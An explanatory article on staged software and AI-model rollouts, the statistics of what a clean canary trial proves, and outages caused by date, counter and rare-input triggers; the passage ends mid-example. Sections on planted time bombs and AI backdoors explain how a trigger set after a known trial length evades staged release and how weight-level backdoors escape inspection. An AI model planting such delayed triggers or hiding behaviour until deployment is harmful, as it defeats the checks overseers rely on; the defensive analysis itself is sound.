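# Conditional and time-delayed failures that defeat staged deployment

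## What a staged rollout checks, and what a trigger is

A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users or machines, with a check before each increase. The change may be a new version of a program, a new setting or a new artificial intelligence model. Engineers release changes this way because tests before release miss some defects, and a defect that reaches one percent of users usually does less damage than one that reaches everybody at once. The method works well against defects that cause trouble soon and often, but badly against a defect that takes effect only under a particular condition, such as a certain date, an unusual input or a sign that the trial is over. A program with such a defect can run normally through the whole trial and produce its first wrong result after the last user has received the change. Some of these defects are mistakes, and others are code that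 somebody planted. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can also acquire conditional behaviour like this in training.

### The steps of a rollout

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers who keep large services running, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with an evaluation of how the change behaves. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, because gas overcame the small birds before it overcame the men. A typical rollout goes like this:

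1. After the ordinary tests, engineers install the new version on a small part of the live service. This part is the canary. The rest, the control, keeps running the old version.
2. The canary receives a share of the real traffic.
3. Monitoring software records the same measurements for the canary and the control, for example how many requests fail and how long the answers take.
4. The new version runs at this scale for a set time, the trial period, which engineers also call soak time or bake time.
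5. A person or an automatic rule compares the two sets of measurements. If the canary is clearly worse, the engineers roll back, which means that they return the canary to the version it ran before. If the two are about equal, they widen the release and repeat the comparison with a larger share, until every machine runs the new version.

An example in Google's chapter shows why it matters to compare the canary with the unchanged part of the service. Suppose a new version fails on 20 percent of requests. If it is released only to a canary with 5 percent of the traffic, 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percent of all requests, fail. That is far fewer than in a full release, but an engineer who watches only the error rate of the whole service may mistake the failures for ordinary noise. Monitoring each version separately shows a 20 percent error rate in the canary and almost no errors in the control.

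An engineer could instead replace the old version completely and compare the service before and after. Google advises against relying on this because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. People use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday, for example. Running both versions side by side cancels out whatever affects them equally, but it can also hide harm that the canary causes. If the canary slows down a database that the control also uses, both get worse together and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends also checking the canary against fixed standards for the service.

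Google's first consideration in setting the length of a trial period is how often the team releases. A team that releases daily cannot give each change a week if it runs one canary at a time, as the chapter strongly advises, and a team that releases twenty times a day has much less time. The release schedule therefore sets a maximum length for the trial, whatever faults the change might contain. The trial also has a minimum length when work comes in long units, such as encoding a video, because the canary has to run for at least one whole unit. By the same reasoning, a one-week trial reveals little about a billing job that runs once a month.

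The choice of metrics narrows the check further. Google suggests picking the few that best reflect problems for users, perhaps no more than a dozen, because each additional metric adds false alarms and maintenance. Early stages rely on the clearest signs, such as crashes and failed requests, while later stages have more traffic and can use subtler ones. A program that quickly returns a wrong sum with a success code passes the early checks.

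### Three things a rollout can supply

When an engineer reports that a change "ran for two weeks without trouble", they may be referring to any of three benefits, and a rollout can provide one without the others.

One is exposure, the number and variety of real conditions that the change has met. Exposure is Google's main argument for canarying, because test environments differ from live ones and tests probably leave out some scenarios. It is easy to confuse with time. If traffic is steady, a canary that gets 1 percent of it for ten days handles as many requests as one that gets 10 percent for one day. The longer trial runs through a weekend and ten nights of scheduled jobs, while the shorter one probably reaches more users and more of their unusual settings. Google asks for enough traffic to make a representative sample (less where requests are similar) and warns that a canary run at a quiet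 hour is unlikely to reveal defects that appear only under heavy load. Statistics can show how much a given number of clean requests proves, but only for conditions like those the canary met.

While a change runs at small scale, people also have time to inspect it by reading the code, studying the logs or trying to break the program on purpose. Unlike exposure, inspection can find a fault that has not yet had any effect, because the faulty code is already there to read. But the rollout provides only exposure if nobody inspects the change, which can happen when everyone assumes that someone else is doing it.

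The last benefit is a limit on how many users a failure reaches. It is the most robust of the three in one respect, because it works even if nobody anticipated or understands the fault. In Google's simple model, the damage is proportional to the traffic that meets the defect, so a defect that causes errors in 20 percent of requests produces an overall error rate of 1 percent when the canary handles 5 percent of traffic. The model covers only availability, meaning whether the service answers, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. A canary that handles 5 percent of requests may have access to every customer's records, and then a leak from it is as bad as a leak from the whole service. The limit also ends when the rollout is complete, so a failure that begins a day later can reach everyone.

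### Faults, failures and triggers

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The cause is a fault, which leads to a failure through an error, a wrong piece of the system's internal state such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. In plainer terms, a failure is wrong behaviour that people can see, and a fault is a defect in code or in a model, whether or not it has caused harm. While a fault is dormant, behaviour looks normal.

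Avižienis and colleagues call the input that activates a dormant fault its "activation pattern"; the everyday word is trigger. A trigger can be a date, a count, an input, a configuration or a cue from the surroundings.

First the trigger occurs, then the fault becomes active and causes an error, which may or may not become a failure. A later step may overwrite the wrong number before anyone uses it, or the error may remain for a long time. For example, a program can write a damaged record on the second day of a trial, and nobody opens it until the accounts close at the end of the quarter. A canary comparison mostly measures failures, so a clean result could mean that the change has no faults, that its trigger has not occurred, or that it has already caused damage where nobody has looked.

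Dormant faults are easy to underestimate. Avižienis and colleagues say that most faults left in large, complex software after development are "elusive": they activate only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. They give no figure, but this is what one would expect, because ordinary tests remove the faults that ordinary use activates. The faults that reach a canary therefore tend to be the ones that activate rarely.

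### Dates, rare conditions and deployment cues

Triggers fall roughly into three kinds, which differ in what would expose them during a trial. The examples below are invented.

Dates and counters come first. This code spreads a budget evenly over the days that remain until the new year:

```
days_left = (date(2027, 1, 1) - date.today()).days
daily_budget = remaining_budget / days_left
```

The program works every day until 1 January 2027, when `days_left` is zero and it stops on a division by zero. Widening the canary in November does not reveal the fault, because all the machines use the same calendar. Counters can cause similar failures, but each machine may have its own counter. A count of milliseconds held in 32 bits returns to zero after about 49.7 days, and a machine that engineers restart every week never reaches that point. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar but more gradual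 problem, software aging, in which unreleased memory, locked files or rounding errors accumulate until the program slows down or fails. The trigger is the amount of use since the last restart, and installing a new version usually involves a restart.

Rare inputs and configurations are the next kind. This code works out a user's local hour from the difference between local time and universal time:

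```
offset_hours = utc_offset_minutes // 60
local_hour = (utc_hour + offset_hours) % 24
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, which is harmless wherever the time difference from UTC is a whole number of hours. Nepal's difference is 5 hours and 45 minutes, but the code uses 5, so the result is wrong for 45 minutes of every hour. A canary whose users all live in Germany can run for a year without triggering this fault, while a much shorter one with users in Kathmandu triggers it on the first morning. Even then, the program returns the wrong hour without an error message, so a monitor that counts failed requests records a success.

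The remaining kind is the deployment cue, anything that lets a program or model tell real use from a test or trial. It need not be sinister:

```
if rollout_percent == 100:
    delete_old_tables()
```

The programmer sensibly wanted to keep the old data until no machine needed it. As a result, the deletion runs only after the full release, so no canary will test it, however long the trial or large the partial rollout. If the deletion removes too much, the engineers find out only after the last increase, and rollback may no longer work because the old version needs the deleted tables.

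Real triggers can combine these. A fault may occur only when a customer pays in two currencies on the last day of a leap year. A long and varied trial may include each condition but never both at once.

### Accidental and planted triggers

In all three examples the programmer meant well. Avižienis and colleagues divide faults made by people according to whether the person intended harm, and among the harmless intentions they separate mistakes, of which the person is unaware, from bad decisions, where the person did what he meant to do and it turned out to be wrong. The time-zone code is a mistake. The deletion at 100 percent could be a bad decision. Code with a malicious purpose can look much the same:

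```
if date.today() >= date(2027, 1, 1):
    delete_all_backups()
```

A logic bomb is code that somebody deliberately plants to do harm when a trigger occurs. If the trigger is a date or a delay, the code is called a time bomb. The counterpart in an AI model is a backdoor, which is behaviour put into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger.

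A clean trial is weaker evidence against a planted trigger than against an accidental one. An accidental trigger is unrelated to the release process, so whether a two-week trial meets it depends on how common the condition is. An engineer can improve the odds with more traffic, more varied users or a longer wait. Somebody who plants a trigger can learn the length of the trial and choose a later date. If a company announces that every change runs at small scale for fourteen days, an attacker loses little by setting the trigger for the thirtieth, and no amount of traffic during the trial will reveal it. Inspection still can if the trigger is in code, because the comparison with the date has to be somewhere in what the machine runs, even if the attacker has disguised it, but a model's weights contain no such line to find.

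### Changes written by AI, and models released in stages

This has become more pressing because AI models now write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and counts lines of code, which measure quantity, not quality. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck. A position paper, *The End of Code Review* (2026), argues that review under this kind of pressure becomes a formality. It proposes that an independent AI agent review the code, with people stepping in when the agent is unsure or the change is risky enough. Anthropic already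 has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. Holding a change at small scale for a few more days takes little attention compared with close human review, and nobody has to judge whether a person or a model wrote the change. However, it also delays good changes, including security repairs.

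Developers also release the models themselves in stages. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a staged plan for GPT-6 Astra, which the company judged could, with the right tools and access but without human direction, find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them. A small group of alpha testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work first, and OpenAI would expand access for defenders later. The general version rolled out faster. It went to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and was to reach ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users "over the coming days", according to the launch wording that Willison (2026) quotes in *GPT‑6 Astra*. The cybersecurity plan resembles a canary because the share of users with access grows, but alpha testers doing advanced security work don't represent the model's later users.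 A first stage that passes without incident therefore does more to limit who can misuse the model than to show how it behaves in everyday use.

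## Calculating what a clean trial period shows

A trial without failures puts an upper limit on how often the new version can fail, as long as the requests in the trial resemble those that come later. Suppose a web service handles 10 million requests a day, and its engineers give a new version 1 percent of the traffic for seven days. The new version handles 100,000 requests a day, or 700,000 over the week, and none fails. The engineers want to know how often it could fail once it has all the traffic.

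### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every request fails with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one request has no effect on the next. A single request then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5 percent chance:

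(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

For 700,000 clean requests, the bound is about 4.3 failures per million, or 43 failures a day after full release at 10 million requests a day. A version with that failure rate has a one in twenty chance of a clean week in the canary. A version that fails on one request in a million has about a 50 percent chance of a clean week (e^−0.7), and at full traffic it fails about ten times a day.

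The 95 percent means that a version worse than the bound passes fewer than one such trial in twenty. It is not the probability that this version is better than the bound, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the trial.

To claim at most one failure a day at full traffic, the engineers need 30 million requests without a failure. That takes 300 days with a 1 percent canary or 30 days with a 10 percent canary. Under these assumptions, only the number of requests matters, so widening the canary works as well as running it longer.

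The number n should include only requests whose failure somebody would have noticed. If the monitoring software catches one wrong answer in ten, the bound on all failures is ten times higher, or about 430 a day in the example. If it catches none, as with the program that returns the wrong hour in Nepal with a success code, there is no bound. Poor records can mislead even when they include every failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They found that a log that counts both types of error together can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

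### Why longer testing gains so little

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs, and applied it to software that controls aircraft. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure is then about 10 billion hours. They calculated how long a test would run, on average, before it produced a single failure:

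| Copies under test | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a reliable estimate, because a test that stops at its first failure has a large statistical error. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of such a system. A web company can easily run 10,000 copies and seldom needs a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in 10 billion hours. The figures therefore don't apply to ordinary releases, but ten times as much evidence still takes ten times as much operation.

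Repairing each fault that a trial reveals makes a program more reliable, but the gains can shrink as testing continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from the testing of a command and control system whose engineers made such repairs. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Almost twelve times as much testing had made the estimated time to the next failure less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures probably appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the program less.

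Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A canary of 50 machines runs for about one machine-year in a week, so it has roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering any particular fault of this kind. But a fleet of 5,000 machines triggers each one about once a year, so if the program contains a hundred of them, the fleet has about two such errors a week.

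Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a program keeps working after a clean test. For an observer who begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further period t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. At full traffic, the example service handles 700,000 requests in about an hour and 40 minutes. Someone who knew only that the canary week was clean should therefore put even odds on a failure within that period after full release. The chance of a clean first day is 0.7 / 10.7, or about 6.5 percent.

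This is too pessimistic for most releases, because engineers know something about a change they have tested and reviewed. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula includes such knowledge, but the result then depends mostly on that knowledge rather than on the trial. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand hours, must more or less believe in that chance before testing begins.

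In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. They objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. Cheaper computers had also made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt then shifts to the equipment that runs the tests and to the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer is right.

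### Inputs too rare for the canary

The bound limits the overall failure rate. An engineer may instead worry about one particular condition, such as an odd combination of settings on which the new version always fails. Suppose that a share ε of requests meets the condition, that the trial has m requests, and that N requests follow after full release. The trial misses the condition with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is close to exp(−mε). The later traffic includes it at least once with probability 1 − exp(−Nε). The chance that both happen is the product:

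exp(−mε) × (1 − exp(−Nε))

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) derive this formula in an appendix to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, their paper on forecasting the rarest and worst behaviour of AI systems. In their example, about one prompt in a hundred million would probably get a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would most likely include none of these, but ten billion prompts in everyday use would include about a hundred.

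For the web service, m is 700,000, and a year of full traffic makes N 3.65 billion:

| How rare the condition is | Expected number in the trial | Expected number in the next year | Chance that the trial misses it and the next year does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 36,500 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.7 | 3,650 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 | 365 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.007 | 36.5 | 99% |
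| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0007 | 3.65 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00007 | 0.365 | 31% |

A condition is most likely to be absent from the trial and then appear in the next year if it is neither common nor extremely rare. A common condition shows up during the canary, and an extremely rare one may not occur in the next year either. A condition with a frequency between about one in a few million and one in a few billion will almost certainly not occur in the trial but will almost certainly occur in the full service. This range is wide because the year's traffic is more than 5,000 times the trial's. A company with less traffic after the release has a narrower range and fewer surprises of this sort.

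Extending the trial barely helps against a condition that occurs in one in a billion requests. For a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once, the canary must handle about 3 billion requests, which takes about 82 years at 100,000 a day. At full traffic, the same number takes 300 days. The first occurrence will therefore almost certainly come after full release, unless an engineer thinks of the condition and tests it deliberately.

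Neither formula includes the damage a failure causes. Three or four occurrences a year are probably acceptable if each produces one error message and the user tries again, but even one may be too many if it deletes a customer's records.

### Trigger dates

More traffic raises the chance of meeting a rare input, but it doesn't bring a date any closer. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a change contains a time bomb. She runs the trial and nothing happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new suspicion:

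P(bomb | clean trial) = P(clean trial | bomb) × P(bomb) / P(clean trial)

If the trigger date falls after the trial ends, a change passes the trial whether or not it contains the bomb. The probability of a clean trial is 1 in both cases, so the probability of a bomb after a clean trial is 1 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.01, the same 1 percent as before. It also stays at 1 percent if other faults could have spoiled the trial, as long as they are equally likely with and without the bomb, because their effect cancels out.

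In practice the engineer doesn't know the date. Suppose she considers every day in the next three years equally likely. The trial covers 7 of 1,095 days, so a change with a bomb passes with probability 1 − 7/1,095, or about 0.9936. Bayes' rule then gives

0.9936 × 0.01 / (0.9936 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00994

The suspicion falls from 1 percent to 0.994 percent. A 90-day trial would lower it to about 0.92 percent, and halving it would take about 550 days. Even these small reductions are too large if an attacker planted the bomb and set it to go off after the trial. A longer wait does more only if people use it to inspect the code.

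This calculation does not include the number of machines. In Butler and Finelli's table, 10,000 copies cut the wait by a factor of 10,000 because each copy adds a chance of failure. With a date trigger, all 10,000 copies run through the same week, so together they provide no more evidence about next January than one copy does.

Butler and Finelli discussed failure probabilities that change over time in a footnote. Testers would have to estimate a separate probability for each moment of interest by putting the system into a state that belongs to that moment and feeding it random inputs. They argued that this makes the problem even harder than their table suggests, and that if the constant case is hopeless, nobody should expect to solve the varying one. They are right about a probability that drifts unpredictably through a flight, but probably too pessimistic about a program whose failures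 depend on the date, because an engineer can pick out a few suspicious dates and set a test machine's clock to them.

### The case for widening in steps

Clean operation still has some value as evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, make the strongest mathematical case for staged release. They call the practice "confidence bootstrapping". Some initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation, and if that goes well, it justifies a larger amount, and so on.

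Their main example is the self-driving car. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure bound, a self-driving car must be driven 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than this target needs only 69 million miles, but that is still far too much to drive before the first sale.

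Bishop and colleagues therefore replace the question. Instead of asking whether the car is safe enough for its whole life, they ask how much further operation the record so far can support. The method works like this:

1. The assessor states a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has none, it will never cause an accident through its design.
2. The system operates for an amount T (miles, trips or requests) without a mishap.
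3. The assessor makes no claim about how often a faulty system would fail. The calculation uses whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst, so a hopeful guess about that rate cannot improve the result.
4. The result is a "confidence horizon", a multiple k of T over which the chance of no mishap stays above the required level.

With P = 0.9, the chance of no mishap over the next 5T is at least 94 percent. One can check this by hand. Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through the first T cleanly. It then gets through all 6T with probability x^6, and the chance of a clean future, given a clean past, is

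(0.9 + 0.1 × x^6) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x)

Its lowest value is 0.94, at about x = 0.69. The worst fault is one that usually stays hidden during the trial and then usually causes a failure in the much longer operation that follows, much like the conditions in the middle of the table above. Reaching 95 percent with k = 5 requires a P of about 0.92.

Applied to the web service, this produces a release schedule. Suppose the engineers are 92 percent confident that the new version has no fault serious enough for a rollback. Seven clean days at 1 percent of traffic give 700,000 requests and a horizon of 3.5 million, exactly enough for seven days at 5 percent. If those are clean too, the total is 4.2 million requests and the horizon is 21 million, which covers seven days at 25 percent. If that stage is also clean, the horizon is 108.5 million requests, or almost eleven days of full traffic, and it keeps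 growing while nothing goes wrong. At 92 percent initial confidence, the calculation therefore justifies the common practice of multiplying traffic by about five at each stage.

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fixed one. With k = 5 and a constant number of cars, two clean months support the next ten. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the multiple in calendar time is √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, and one clean year supports about the next year and a half. A sudden jump in production temporarily shortens the horizon, and Bishop and colleagues suggest phasing in the increase if it would shorten the horizon too much.

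The method depends heavily on P, the chance that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial P is plausible for a simple, well-verified safety system, such as one that brakes before a fixed obstacle. They don't think it is plausible for the whole software of a car on public roads, so there they let the assessor assume a very low failure rate instead of zero. This works for an early period of limited operation, but a single mishap removes all the confidence it gives.

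A team that releases web software might estimate P from its own record. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other knowledge, the expected chance of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eleven good releases in a row would give 12/13, or 92 percent. But the team knows only that these releases have not failed yet. If one of them contains a fault that is triggered only on a leap day, the team has counted it as a success, and P is too high.

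### Which triggers break the assumption

Bishop and colleagues assume that mishaps on different demands are independent and equally probable, and that this probability stays the same after the trial. They acknowledge that neither the vehicle nor its use may change, and that the demands in the trial must have the same mix of characteristics as later ones. Data from summer driving, for example, cannot support claims about winter, and one test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will run. They accept independence as a reasonable approximation when mishaps are rare. Salako and Muhammad make a similar assumption about repeated decisions by a car's software, but call it approximate at best because successive decisions can be connected.

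The failure probability p is an average over all the conditions in which the program runs. For each condition, multiply its share of the requests by the chance of failure when it occurs, and add the products:

p = (share of condition 1 × failure chance in condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × failure chance in condition 2) + …

The trial limits this sum only for the shares that existed during the trial. A condition with a share of zero could have any failure chance up to 1 without affecting the result. Its share may rise after the release, raising p even though the program is unchanged.

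Rare inputs violate the assumption least. If they arrive evenly, p is constant and the formulas hold, though the results are discouraging. But unusual inputs often come in clusters. Suppose one customer has a currency setting that crashes the new version, and sends 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests. If the canary takes a random 1 percent of requests, it receives about 70 of that customer's requests in a week, and the engineers find the fault on the first day. If it takes a random 1 percent of customers, there is a 99 percent chance that it receives none. The trial has 700,000 requests either way, but when the canary samples by customer, the useful sample size is closer to the number of customers sampled.

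A date trigger violates the assumption. The failure probability is zero before the date and may be 1 on every request after it. Suppose the web service runs cleanly for 100 days at full traffic. With P = 0.92, the bootstrapping formula gives about 99 percent confidence in the next 30 days, and the figure rises with every further clean day. But if the 8 percent of doubt was about a fault triggered by a future date, it should still be 8 percent, because the clean days provide no evidence about that fault. The initial 92 percent confidence still holds, since a program without the fault will never fail from it.

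Counters behave similarly, except that each machine has its own. If the final stage of the rollout restarts most of the fleet on one day, the millisecond counters on those machines will return to zero on the same day seven weeks later. The failures are then far from independent, so spare machines offer little protection.

When a failure depends on a deployment cue, the end of the trial is the change in conditions that triggers it. In the case of the tables deleted at 100 percent deployment, each clean stage lengthens the calculated horizon, so the horizon is longest just before the deletion.

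### Reusing evidence when conditions change

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, argue that clean operation before a change in a system or its use should count as some evidence of safety afterwards, if there are good reasons to think that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. They regard it as too wasteful to discard the earlier evidence and restart testing after any change, as a strict statistician would require.

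The reasons have to be stated in the right form. In earlier calculations, the assessor had assumed only that the new system was probably no less safe than the old one. More clean operation of the old system at first raised confidence in the new one, but after about 500 million clean demands in one example, it began to lower it. An extremely safe predecessor is hard to match, so the better the old system turns out to be, the more weight the assessor has to give to the possibility that the new one is worse.

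The 2022 paper removes this oddity with a stronger condition, "unconditional improvement". The assessor must believe, with some probability φ, that the new situation is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent safety monitor, so that the new system can fail dangerously only in cases where the old one would also have failed. Even then, unlimited clean operation of the old system raises the guaranteed confidence in the new one only to φ. Any further confidence has to come from operation under the new conditions.

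*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a self-driving car that stays the same while the seasons change. The car drives through autumn and winter without failure, and the assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of traffic scenarios in the colder months and 9 percent in the warmer ones. This difference is the basis for 90 percent confidence that the warmer months are no worse. After 200 clean scenarios in the new season, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in a thousand is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season raises it to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more new ones would. Further old scenarios add less and less.

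This small numerical example uses invented inputs and covers only the easy direction, from winter to summer. It also uses the weaker assumption under which the 2022 paper found that confidence can eventually fall, so the gain may not hold far beyond 1,000 scenarios. Still, discounting old evidence at about eight to one seems more sensible than counting all of it or none.

In a staged rollout, the canary is the old situation and the full release is the new one. If the full release only adds more traffic of the same kind, the engineers have good grounds for a high φ. If it will also go through its first month-end or serve its first customers in a new country, they need a specific reason to believe that these conditions are no worse, and a clean canary week doesn't provide one. An engineer who has read the line of code that deletes the old tables when the rollout reaches 100 percent would set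 φ close to zero until somebody has tested the deletion.

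## Listing the conditions the trial left out, and testing them early

Engineers can create many rare conditions on purpose, but only those they have thought of, so they first need to list the conditions the trial left out. Past outages are a good guide to what belongs on the list. The faults below were all accidental, and each was fully deployed before anyone noticed it.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

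Google Cloud rents computing to other companies, whose programs send it requests. For each request, a Google program called Service Control checks, among other things, that the customer has permission and is within its quota, the amount of use Google allows. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its rules, called policies, from that region's database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies every policy change to all regions within seconds.

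On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. Engineers released it region by region and saw no problems. But the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, such a change entered the database with some fields blank by mistake, and every region soon had a copy. Service Control read the policy, reached the new code, tried to use a value that did not exist and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

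Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, but they didn't finish applying it everywhere until about 40 minutes after the outage began. In some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025) reports that the whole disruption, including knock-on effects, lasted about seven hours.

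The rollout had shown that the new version could start and that the old checks still worked. It never ran the new checks, so their sample size was zero and the zero-failure bound put no limit on their failure rate. Congdon (2025), an engineer who analyzed Google's report, suggested that the team may have gone ahead because they thought the gradual release protected them, not knowing that the new code had never run, or because they were relying on the off switch.

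### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that passes requests between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers against a newly published security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually raising a memory limit across the network from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that it could inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit. The tool wasn't needed at the time and didn't affect customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off, using a separate system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds.

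The tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the network evaluate a further set of rules. To disable it, the engineers used a kill switch, a control for quickly turning off a rule that misbehaves. They had used the kill switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule. The proxy, the program that handles each request, correctly skipped the rule. A later step then collected the results, roughly like this:

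```
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = all_results[rule.execute.index]
```

Because the proxy had skipped the rule, `rule.execute` did not exist, and the request ended in an error. According to Cloudflare (2025), this affected customers who used both an older version of the proxy and the company's managed set of rules, and who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the setting.

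The error had gone undetected in the code for many years because engineers had never used the kill switch to disable an "execute" rule, although such rules were common and they had used the kill switch before. Those years at full scale gave far more evidence that the proxy worked than any canary could have, but only for the code paths that had run. Long service can even do harm if it persuades engineers that old code needs no further testing.

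Both companies released their code gradually, and in both cases a small change to data or settings then reached every machine at once.

### Dates and counters

A computer stores a counter in a fixed number of bits, so it has a largest value. When the count passes that value, the counter overflows, which usually means that it jumps to zero or to a negative number. How long this takes depends on the number of bits and on what the program counts:

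| Count at which it overflows | Unit | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 2^31 = 2,147,483,648 | milliseconds | 24.9 days |
| 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 | milliseconds | 49.7 days |
| 2^31 | hundredths of a second | 248.6 days |
| 2^15 = 32,768 | hours | 3 years and 270 days |
| 2^31 | seconds since the start of 1970 | until 19 January 2038 |

A fault in the Boeing 787 fits the third row. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in the Federal Register (2015) that each of the airplane's generator control units contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode at the same time, and the airplane would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA did not give the counter's size, but it was very likely a signed 32-bit count of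 hundredths of a second, which would overflow after just over 248 days.

Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off each 787's power at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take about an hour and cost $85. This interval allows for one missed shutdown, because the next is due by day 240. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the shutdowns with new software.

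The 787 had other faults of this kind. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) dealt with a check for out-of-date data that might stop working after 51 days of continuous power. Later that year the FAA required new software for the flight control modules, partly because of a report that all three modules might reset at once after 22 days. A shutdown every 120 days would not have prevented either fault. An airline that shut its airplanes down every two weeks would have avoided all three faults without learning that they existed.

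Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sold solid-state drives that failed after 32,768 hours of operation, so a customer would have had to run a trial for almost four years to see the failure. The number suggests that the drives counted hours with a signed 16-bit integer, whose largest value is 32,767, although HPE attributed the failures only to a defect in the supplier's firmware, the software built into the drive. *HPE Advisory*, from the Irish government's cybersecurity center (NCSC Ireland), repeated HPE's warning that drives installed at the same time might fail at about the same time, in which case a spare copy on a second drive could be lost too.

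HPE learned of the 32,768-hour defect in November 2019 and of a 40,000-hour defect in February 2020. Based on when it began shipping the drives, it calculated that nearly all of them were safe until at least October 2020, so most customers had eight months to install the fix. BugZero, a database of product defects, lists a third, unrelated fault at 70,000 hours. Neither 40,000 nor 70,000 is a power of two, so an engineer who tested only the limits in the table above would have missed both defects.

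Date faults can be just as simple. Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, had a program that created a security certificate for each new virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. The certificate was valid for one year, and the program worked out the last day by adding 1 to the year:

```
valid_to = date(today.year + 1, today.month, today.day)
```

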